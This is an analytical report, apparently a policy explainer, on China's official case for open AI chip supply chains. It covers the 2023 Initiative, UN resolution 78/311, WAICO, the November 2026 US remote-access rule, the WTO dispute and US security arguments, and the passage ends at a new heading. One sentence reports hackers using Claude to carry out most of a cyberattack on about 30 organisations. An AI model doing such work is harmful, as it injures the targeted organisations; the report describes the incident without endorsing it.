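# China's official case for open, non-discriminatory AI supply chains

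## What China has proposed since 2023, and what the texts say about supply chains

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has argued that every country has an equal right to develop artificial intelligence (AI), and that no state should block others from the chips and technology they need to do so. It has made this case in several international documents: the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a UN General Assembly resolution of 2024, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025, and the agreement that 29 countries signed in July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Most of these are declarations. The 2023 initiative has the most direct wording on supply chains.

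The AI supply chain is the sequence of inputs behind an AI system: minerals, chipmaking equipment, chips, data centres, software and models. Chipmaking is its most concentrated part. Developers train and run large models in data centres that each hold thousands of specialised chips, and the processing power of these chips is called compute. Nvidia, a US company, designs the largest share of the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Yao (2026) describes the wider result in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, in which a few countries and leading companies hold the advantage in compute, data, models and standards, while many developing countries face high costs and lack basic infrastructure.

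With so few suppliers, a government with authority over one of them can slow AI development in another country. It usually does this through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling listed goods or technology abroad. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed such controls on sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it has revised the rules several times since.

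Three government bodies speak for China on AI supply chains. The Foreign Ministry publishes the diplomatic texts and answers reporters' questions about them. The Commerce Ministry handles trade disputes and runs China's own export controls. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) writes economic plans, some of which now cover AI cooperation abroad. The two ministries reserve their sharpest language for statements about particular US rules. The documents below address governments in general, especially those of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries.

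### Equal rights and the supply-chain sentence

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) on 18 October 2023. The official English text, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has eleven short paragraphs under the line "we would like to suggest the following". The fourth contains nearly everything about access. In it, China asserts that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. China also opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", new barriers, and the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the global AI supply chain.

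"Unilateral coercive measures" is Beijing's term for sanctions and trade restrictions that one state imposes without UN authority. US chip controls fit that description, although the paragraph names no country. "Technological monopolies" is wider and vaguer, since a company or a country can dominate a technology without refusing to sell it. The text does not define the AI supply chain or list the goods in it. Read literally, the sentence covers refined minerals as well as chips, and it applies to any government that restricts either.

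An equal right to develop AI is also weaker than a right to buy the means of developing it. A government could accept that nobody may forbid Kenya or China to build AI systems and still hold that nobody has to supply them with chips. The 2023 Initiative partly addresses this gap by opposing obstruction, but China nowhere undertakes to supply anything or asks others to. The closest it comes is a call to share AI knowledge and release AI technologies on open-source terms, so that anyone may download, use and modify them. That helps with software and models but does little for a country that has no chips to run them on.

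The seventh paragraph of the 2023 Initiative uses "non-discrimination" in the AI ethics sense of avoiding bias against groups of people. It concerns bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender in collecting data, designing algorithms and building products. The word is easy to misread because in trade it means treating all countries' buyers and sellers alike. The best-known example is the World Trade Organization's most-favoured-nation rule, under which a member must extend to every other member the best terms it gives to any. The Initiative's fourth paragraph contains the trade idea without using the word, so anyone arguing that China called for non-discriminatory supply in 2023 has to rely on that paragraph.

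### "Non-discriminatory" in a UN resolution

The word first appeared in its commercial sense the following summer, in UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). China and 27 other countries, including Algeria, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Nigeria, sponsored the draft in late June, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July.

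Only paragraph 6 of the resolution bears on supply. In it, the Assembly asks the international community for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. In paragraph 7 the Assembly addresses discrimination in the ethical sense, and encourages states to act against "racism, discrimination and other forms of algorithmic bias".

Beijing's reading of paragraph 6 is plausible. The preamble includes sale and procurement in the life cycle of an AI system, alongside design, development and use. A government that lets its companies sell to buyers in one country but not in another is discriminating in the ordinary commercial sense. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, made this connection at the time. He told reporters that China did not think US actions fostered an inclusive business environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts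 Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

A government that restricts chips has several answers, all of them in the same text:

- The life cycle belongs to AI systems. A chip is an input to a system, and hardware is not on the list of stages.
- Paragraph 6 covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, which leaves room to argue about who qualifies.
- The resolution is confined to the non-military domain, and military use is the main ground Washington gives for its controls.
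- Where the Assembly encourages the transfer of technology, it adds "on mutually agreed terms", so the holder of a technology may decline.

The rest of the resolution's wording is also milder than China's own. Where the 2023 Initiative refers to equal rights, the resolution refers to "equal opportunities" and couples them with respect for intellectual property. It does not use the phrases "supply chain" or "unilateral coercive measures". Instead, it expresses concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development, which a government that considers its export controls lawful can agree to without conceding anything.

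Even so, the wording matters because of how it passed. Razdan, in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, correctly calls the text non-binding, since the Assembly can recommend such measures to states but cannot order them. But the Assembly adopted it without a vote, so no government forced a count, and the United States supported it. Of all the phrases China has promoted on access to AI, this is the one China can quote to Washington as language the United States accepted. The adoption is good evidence that governments are willing to endorse a non-discriminatory market for AI in general terms, but weak evidence that they meant chips, because joining a consensus does not commit a state to another state's reading of every paragraph.

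### Milder wording in 2025 and 2026

China's next major text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), did not build on paragraph 6. The 13-point plan came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. It contains neither "supply chain" nor "non-discriminatory", and it drops the earlier references to monopolies, coercive measures, exclusive groups and the equal right to develop AI. It mentions discrimination once, as something to remove from data, and chips once, in the point on energy and the environment, which recommends "low-power chips" as a green technology.

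Only two phrases remain of the argument about access. The first, in point 2, is a call for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". These could include export controls, but the phrase is listed with innovation-friendly policy and the coordination of regulations, and it could as easily mean incompatible standards. The second, in point 5 on open-source software, is a call to "enable the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources".

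"Non-sensitive" is the most important word in the plan for supply chains, but the plan does not define it or name anyone to decide what counts. In practice each government decides for itself, and a government that has put a chip on an export-control list has already decided that the chip is sensitive. The United States and China could therefore both sign point 5 and keep their existing control lists. Point 5 permits whatever the 2023 sentence on supply chains was meant to rule out.

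The plan makes more positive proposals than the 2023 Initiative did. Point 4 calls for faster construction of data centres and computing power, and for helping the Global South gain real access to AI. Point 12 encourages the leading AI countries to take "concrete actions", such as joint work on AI infrastructure, shared laboratories, training programmes, common datasets, and events that match suppliers with buyers. The examples have no quantities or deadlines, and a country could do all of them without selling any advanced chips.

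China did not withdraw the 2023 text, and both ministries kept attacking US chip rules by name, so the change may not be a retreat. More likely, Beijing wanted a document that many governments could support without taking its side against Washington, and moved the dispute to other channels, though the plan itself gives no explanation.

Xi's speech at the same conference a year later fits that pattern. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), delivered on 17 July 2026, does not mention chips, export controls or supply chains. In his one sentence on the dispute, Xi calls on countries to stand together against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and against any state putting its own security ahead of everyone else's. Beijing uses "overstretching" to accuse a state of labelling ordinary commerce a security matter in order to restrict it. The sentence appears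 in the part of the speech about risk and keeping AI under human control, not the part about openness. It criticizes the justification for controls rather than the controls themselves, which were the target of the 2023 sentence. It also implicitly concedes that national security has some proper scope in AI, without defining the limits of that scope.

The other leaders on stage spoke more directly about hardware. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, wanted AI governance to cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics, and that Hun Manet, the Cambodian prime minister, asked for developing countries to have broader access to advanced models and computing power.

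Xi promised that over five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes, set up centres for applying AI with six regional groupings (among them the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations), and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. These are the most definite commitments in any of China's texts on AI cooperation, with numbers that outsiders can check. They cover training and applications but include no chips and no stated amount of compute. In the Fudan report, written for a forum at the same conference, Yao and colleagues give a warning that seems relevant here: cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, access to platforms and short courses, and should build up local computing infrastructure and skills.

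A separate plan, which the NDRC and other departments released on the same day, covers computing power as one of its eight areas. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) summarises that area as "more inclusive intelligent computing services", and Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) as inclusive access to AI computing power. Neither summary gives an amount, a price or a list of eligible countries. The word "services" suggests that countries would rent compute from a Chinese provider, which would let them use chips without owning them but leave them dependent on the provider to keep the service running. That may be enough for a ministry that wants to run a translation model next month, but it is different from an open market in chips. The offer also covers only what China would provide, and includes no demand that other suppliers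 lift restrictions.

### WAICO

The Chinese government proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation on 26 July 2025, the day the 2025 Action Plan came out. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), no country had formally announced that it would join until the signing.

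The signing took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, so that the technology develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but the organisation is outside the UN system. This departs somewhat from the 2023 Initiative, in which China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI.

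Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement. The ministry's account is ambiguous because it first reports that Wang Yi, the foreign minister, signed for China, and then that representatives of 29 countries signed, which could mean 29 or 30 in all. *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, counts Russia, China and 27 other countries. kt.kz's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the same total, citing Kazakhstan's AI ministry, which also names China as one of the 29. Other signatories include Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and Serbia.

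*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to 37. On 9 November the Foreign Ministry put the number of founding members at 38, so at least one more had presumably signed by then.

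Governments usually have to ratify or accept a treaty of this kind at home before it enters into force. Xi told the conference on 17 July that WAICO had "come into being", which was true politically but not yet legally. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first to ratify it and spoke of the organisation as still in preparation (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decision published on 18 November. According to Sputnik, the Russian Foreign Ministry is to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that Beijing is collecting the ratifications. Neither government's announcement gives the number of ratifications needed or a date for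 entry into force.

Of these documents, only the agreement can create duties under international law. The 2023 Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and Xi's speech are declarations, and his pledges of training and weather systems bind China politically at most. The NDRC's plan is Chinese domestic policy, which Beijing can change at will. Any international legal duty on supply would therefore have to come from promises WAICO's members made to one another in the agreement.

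Everything the signatories have disclosed suggests that the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization does not address supply chains. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a Xinhua report published three days after the signing, lists what the agreement covers (purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership) and the organisation's three priorities. The first is to help countries build their AI capacity through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research, with the aim of widening access to AI technologies and services. The second is to match supply with demand among members and encourage shared open-source projects. The third is to support the UN's role. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026), from a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities,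 gives a similar account, with common technical standards, interoperability and open source as the main functions.

These descriptions present access as an aim that members will pursue together. They don't mention a duty to sell chips, license technology or refrain from export controls. Kazakhstan put a draft of the agreement out for public comment before the signing, and Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* describes it as creating a platform for cooperation, for civilian purposes only. Only the articles of the signed agreement could completely settle whether it includes such a duty. But a binding promise of open supply would be the most newsworthy thing in the treaty, and it would be odd for Beijing to leave it out of its publicity.

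Beijing instead publicised the freedom that members would keep. 孙 and 周 reported that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and brings no "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. That reassurance probably helped recruit members, since a government could sign without choosing between Chinese and American suppliers. It is also consistent with WAICO leaving members, including China, free to set their own export policies. Even a stricter treaty could not have restricted the US controls that Beijing objects to most, because treaties bind only the states that join them and the United States has not signed.

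## Beijing's case against US chip controls

No treaty obliges the United States to sell chips to China, so Beijing has to rely on persuasion. Its case comes mostly from Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry spokespeople, who condemn new US rules in short replies to reporters. They repeat stock phrases and rarely explain their reasoning. Read alongside the 2023 Initiative, their replies contain six claims, some much stronger than others.

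### The six claims

Beijing's broadest claim is that the controls violate every country's equal right to develop AI, which Xi asserted in the Initiative on 18 October 2023. The reasoning seems to be that advanced AI needs large amounts of compute, so a government that cuts off another country's compute violates that right. The need for compute is not seriously disputed, but the conclusion also depends on what countries owe one another, which the Initiative does not address.

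Beijing most often accuses Washington of overstretching national security. He Yongqian, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson, said on 4 June 2026 that the United States had repeatedly abused export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). She was probably responding to new US guidance. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance confirmed that advanced chips need a licence when they go to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself operates. She assumed that some security restrictions are legitimate and that these ones are not, but her reply included no test for telling the two apart, so her charge is hard to check.

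In the same reply, He called on the United States to "stop its discriminatory measures against China". She meant discrimination in the trade sense, and the charge is partly right. The main US controls don't formally single out China, because they apply to companies from all countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. But China is by far the largest market in that group, and US officials openly describe it as the target. The US government responds that China's military ambitions make it a different kind of buyer.

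Beijing also objects that the controls apply to trade between companies in other countries, which it calls "long-arm jurisdiction". For example, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world could break US rules. On 21 May 2025, China's Commerce Ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the US measure might be violating China's law against foreign sanctions. Companies in third countries then faced pressure from both governments.

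Beijing's claim that the controls destabilise a supply chain everyone uses can be tested against evidence, but the 4 June statement that they had severely affected the stability of the global semiconductor supply chain included no figures. There is better evidence that the rules are unpredictable than that they have caused shortages. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes one example. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

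Beijing's last claim is that the controls protect a US technological lead. Chinese officials often call this hegemony, but the ministries' replies of June and November 2026 do not use that word or "weaponize". The nearest phrase in the recent replies is the Foreign Ministry's charge, on 17 November, that Washington is "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. The Chinese term behind "weaponize", 工具化, is milder and means "turning into a tool".

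US officials have supplied some of the evidence for this claim. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule making it easier to license chips such as Nvidia's H200 for sale to China. Applications had faced a presumption of denial, but BIS would now review them case by case if they met certain conditions. It justified the change by citing "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Ten months later, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed a much tighter rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). So US officials have defended both looser and tighter controls as ways to keep the lead. The security reasons may still be sincere,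 since a government can believe that its security depends on being ahead, but these statements make it difficult to present the controls as a narrow measure against military use.

### The US rule of 16 November 2026

The tighter rule is the best recent test of Beijing's claims, because it covers chips that never enter China. According to Stanciuc, in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (2026), US law had until then let Chinese companies rent top Nvidia chips by the hour in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and other foreign countries. BIS takes a stricter view of some past arrangements, but Morrison Foerster call its claims about their legal status "contestable assertions". BIS released the rule on 16 November as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, while the public could still comment.

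Press accounts usually reduce the rule to a ban on renting or a licence for five countries. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is more complicated. It refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Its main terms are:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a "significant volume" of compute to a Chinese customer. BIS will review applications case by case.
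- A customer counts as Chinese if it, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China or Macau. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is therefore covered. The same test applies to the other arms-embargoed countries.
- A data centre that already provided such compute before the rule came out has 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, which runs to 17 February 2027. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions".
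- Separately, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.
- The remote-access licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

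Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" compute at 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that work as a unified whole. TPP stands for total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's speed. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of each operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The 2 is there because this counts as two operations. Chipmakers' published speeds normally count both already, so it is enough to multiply the published speed by the bit length. The fastest version of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. (Nvidia also advertises a doubled figure that assumes many of the numbers are zero, which the US formula ignores.)

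989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is thus about 758 H100s, or 95 standard eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's newer B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, about 333 chips are enough to reach it. A university group or small company could rent far fewer chips than that, but a Chinese company training a large model would probably exceed the threshold.

These terms are the best support for the long-arm charge. The rule covers transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. If a Malaysian data centre bought chips for local customers and later switched them to a Chinese customer, it could need a US licence, even though no chip had moved and no American company was involved. BIS also lists consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the US export-control system. The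 Foreign Ministry's phrase "economic coercion" fairly describes that threat, although Washington would say it is only enforcing conditions on its own technology.

The rule also discriminates between companies within the five named countries, which neither ministry mentioned in its reply. A local company there needs a licence for advanced chips, but an American-owned competitor may not need one. Malaysia or Brazil could object to that without taking China's side on anything else.

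The evidence is mixed on whether the controls overstretch the concept of national security. BIS made some effort to separate ordinary commerce from security by exempting recommender systems, which it did not think posed the same threat, and leaving small rentals unrestricted. Above the threshold, however, the licence requirement depends mainly on where the customer is headquartered. A Chinese drug company and a Chinese weapons contractor would both need a licence, and the officials reviewing their applications would have to make any distinction between them.

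### The replies of 17 November, and the summit

Both ministries replied the next day. The table compares their replies with the six claims. It uses the English versions in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) for the Foreign Ministry and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) for the Commerce Ministry.

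| Claim | Foreign Ministry | Commerce Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Equal right to develop AI | Absent | Absent |
| Overstretched national security | Washington "repeatedly overstretched the concept" | Washington "generalized the concept" |
| Discrimination against China | Absent as a separate charge | Absent |
| Interference in third countries | "Long-arm jurisdiction"; interference in trade and scientific cooperation | Interference in trade between Chinese and foreign companies |
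| Unstable supply chain | Disruption of global industrial and supply chains | Disruption of global semiconductor supply chains |
| Protection of a US lead | Partly: suppression of China's high-tech industries | Absent |

"Overstretched" and "generalized" translate the same Chinese verb, 泛化, as the original texts in Phoenix Television's report (2026) and National Business Daily (2026) show. More notably, the first row is empty. Neither ministry invoked the equal right to develop AI against a rule that restricts compute in four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, although that right is central to China's diplomatic case to the Global South. The spokespeople may have kept to the standard language of trade disputes, or a universal right may be less useful in a bilateral dispute than a complaint about a broken bargain.

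Both ministries charged that the remote-access rule went against understandings between the two countries, which the Commerce Ministry attributed to the two heads of state, but neither said which promise Washington had broken. The clearest public bargain on export controls dates from Trump and Xi's talks in South Korea in autumn 2025. As Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) explains, the United States then suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklists to the affiliates of listed companies, and China suspended new restrictions on rare earths. Washington has kept its side of the bargain. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the US suspension to 10 January 2027, only a week before BIS released the remote-access rule. Unless the leaders made a broader promise in private, the new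 rule looks more like a breach of the bargain's spirit than of its published terms.

The Commerce Ministry asked for consultations and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The rule took effect two days later, but China appears to have taken no countermeasures against it by early December. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) offers one explanation, from Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis. She said officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions inside the US administration, which gives them a reason to protect Xi's relationship with Trump.

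The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On chips, however, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes remained. EconoTimes also reported no new agreement on advanced technology in *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The next deadline is 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce and the suspension of the affiliates rule are both due to expire.

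### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

On 12 December 2022, two months after the United States imposed its first broad chip controls, China also took its case to the World Trade Organization (WTO) as dispute DS615. Trade law suits Beijing better than the language of AI rights because it contains actual duties. Two of them, both in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), matter most here.

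The most-favoured-nation rule in Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers exports as well as imports. If the United States lets a chip go to Germany without a licence, it must in principle let the same chip go to China on the same terms. Article XI forbids most export restrictions other than duties and taxes, including those imposed through licences. A system that requires licences for China and often refuses them is hard to reconcile with either article, so China would probably win a challenge unless an exception applied.

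The United States relies on the security exception in Article XXI. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include a "war or other emergency in international relations" and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. Washington reads the words "it considers" to mean that each member judges for itself and that a WTO panel cannot review the decision.

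In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that it could examine whether the circumstances listed in the security exception really existed. On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its chip complaint, panels rejected the US security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, in cases that China and three other members had brought. China could therefore expect a panel to review the chip controls, but it could not be confident of winning. Advanced chips have much clearer military uses than most imported steel, so a panel might well accept a security defence for them.

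Even a panel ruling in China's favor would have little practical effect. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which stops the ruling from becoming binding, as the United States did in the steel cases. China appears never to have asked for a panel in DS615, although the rules let a complainant do so after 60 days of failed consultations. The dispute therefore formally records China's objection, but no adjudicator has ruled on whether the chip controls are lawful.

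### The anti-discrimination investigation

On 13 September 2025, a day before trade talks with the United States in Madrid, China's Commerce Ministry opened an "anti-discrimination" investigation into US measures against China's chip industry. It used a domestic procedure under China's Foreign Trade Law, which allows the government to respond in kind when another country discriminates against China in trade. The same day, the ministry opened a separate investigation into whether US companies were selling certain older types of chip in China at unfairly low prices.

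Unlike the WTO complaint, the investigation put the discrimination claim before an authority that could act on it. But that authority was China's Commerce Ministry, which had been condemning the US controls for years. A finding of discrimination would have given China a domestic legal basis for retaliation, but it would have been weak evidence that the controls were discriminatory under international rules.

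The timing suggests that Beijing also wanted something to bargain with. After the leaders' talks in South Korea, the White House announced on 1 November 2025 that China would move to end its investigations of US companies in the chip supply chain. It gave antitrust and anti-dumping cases as examples. It did not name the anti-discrimination investigation, which concerned US government policies rather than a company. That investigation seems to have lapsed or stalled without a published finding.

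### What the argument needs in order to succeed

An equal right to develop AI does not by itself oblige any state to sell chips. Beijing therefore needs another principle, and its statements suggest two possible ones.

One possible basis for Beijing's case is a duty not to obstruct trade between others. The US government does not make AI chips, but it stops Nvidia from selling them to China, which Nvidia would like to do. Under the November rule, it also stops data centres in Malaysia or Thailand from renting chips to willing Chinese customers. On this view, Washington is blocking trade between a willing buyer and seller, which goes further than declining to trade. The principle is weakest when applied to Nvidia, because governments everywhere claim the power to regulate what their own companies export. It is stronger for a foreign data centre that bought its chips before November 2026, when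 it had less reason to expect that serving its customers would require a US licence. For chips sold since then, Washington can answer that the buyer knew the conditions.

The other possible basis for China's case is the trade rules that both countries have accepted. They create a duty not to restrict exports or discriminate between destinations, and this duty does not depend on any special right to AI. But the rules include a security exception, so China would have to show that the exception does not cover advanced chips.

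Both arguments depend on the charge that Washington overstretches the concept of national security. Xi's speech of July 2026 implies that national security has a legitimate place in AI policy, and a duty not to obstruct would presumably give way to a serious enough threat. Washington may be able to defend discrimination, interference in third countries and even some disruption of supply if large-scale compute in Chinese hands poses such a threat, but otherwise Beijing's complaints are very hard to answer. In their replies, the ministries assert that the threat is exaggerated but do not address the US evidence for it.

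## The US case for restricting chips, and the evidence on it

Washington's case begins with the military and intelligence uses of large amounts of compute. In a 2024 rule reproduced by FR Tracker, the Commerce Department listed electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, mass surveillance and jamming, and cited a US intelligence assessment that China was pursuing AI for surveillance and intelligent weapons. Cyberattacks have since become a stronger example. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an attack on about 30 organisations. Chip controls could not have prevented that attack, because the hackers used an American model over the internet. But a similar model on Chinese servers would be more worrying, since no American company could cut off the user.

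US officials argue that these uses justify a broad restriction because they can't tell military buyers from civilian ones in China. The same chip can train a shopping assistant one week and a targeting system the next. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces, and a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. A buyer could promise civilian use in good faith and later come under pressure to break the promise. US officials might never find out, because they need Beijing's cooperation to inspect data centres in China.

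The broadest US argument is that a lead in advanced AI is itself a security interest. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes denying compute to adversaries as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". On this view, a Chinese company's best model matters to US security even if the company never works for the army, because the state could use the model and the expertise behind it whenever it chose.

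It follows from the US argument that treating all buyers equally would be a mistake. If Washington had to offer every country the same terms, it would have to either sell to suppliers of the Chinese military as freely as to a Norwegian hospital or restrict sales to both. The Biden administration's worldwide licensing system of January 2025 moved partly towards restricting everyone, and Morrison Foerster notes that industry and US partners protested. For Washington, treating China differently is a less disruptive way to deal with a risk that comes mainly from China.

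The argument about military use limits which restrictions can be justified, because officials can ask what a particular chip or customer would add to China's armed forces. The argument about keeping the US lead in AI could justify almost any restriction on a Chinese AI company as a security measure, since almost any commercial success for such a company narrows the lead. That is close to what Beijing means by overstretching the concept of national security. Whether the charge is fair depends a good deal on how Washington has used the controls.

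### Military buyers and smuggled chips

Chinese procurement records show that the military buys American AI chips. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 24 public contracts from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. Reuters reported in January 2024 that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had continued to obtain restricted Nvidia chips, mostly in small numbers. A later CSET study supports the US argument about military-civil fusion, finding that most organisations that won several AI contracts from the military in 2023 and 2024 were private companies or universities rather than traditional state-owned arms makers.

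The public tenders cover very few chips compared with commercial demand. They leave out classified purchases, so the true total is higher, but many military applications probably need only dozens or hundreds of chips. Export controls are unlikely to keep so few chips from a determined government, but they have a better chance of limiting the tens of thousands a company needs to train a leading model. The procurement evidence confirms that the military risk is real, but the scale of the controls makes more sense as an attempt to preserve the US lead.

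The smuggling cases involve much larger quantities. In December 2025 the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* described a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 5,000 chips. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty. According to a complaint against another defendant, workers in US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts.

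In a larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) put the value of the smuggled chips at about $2.5 billion, but eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* gives that figure for the servers the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. It reports that about $510 million of servers went to China in three weeks of April and May 2025. These are allegations, and prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself.

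In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The statement also covered Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. The criminal investigation was still open. Court cases include only the smugglers who were caught, so researchers have tried to estimate the rest. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the think tank relied on press reports, sellers' claims and other indirect evidence.

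Smuggling on this scale supports Washington's claim that it cannot rely on buyers' promises, and it explains the November 2026 rule on data centres abroad. It is weaker evidence of military use, because chatbot developers and weapons laboratories have the same reason to smuggle chips. The court papers that describe the Chinese customers mostly describe technology companies.

### Selling the chips for a fee

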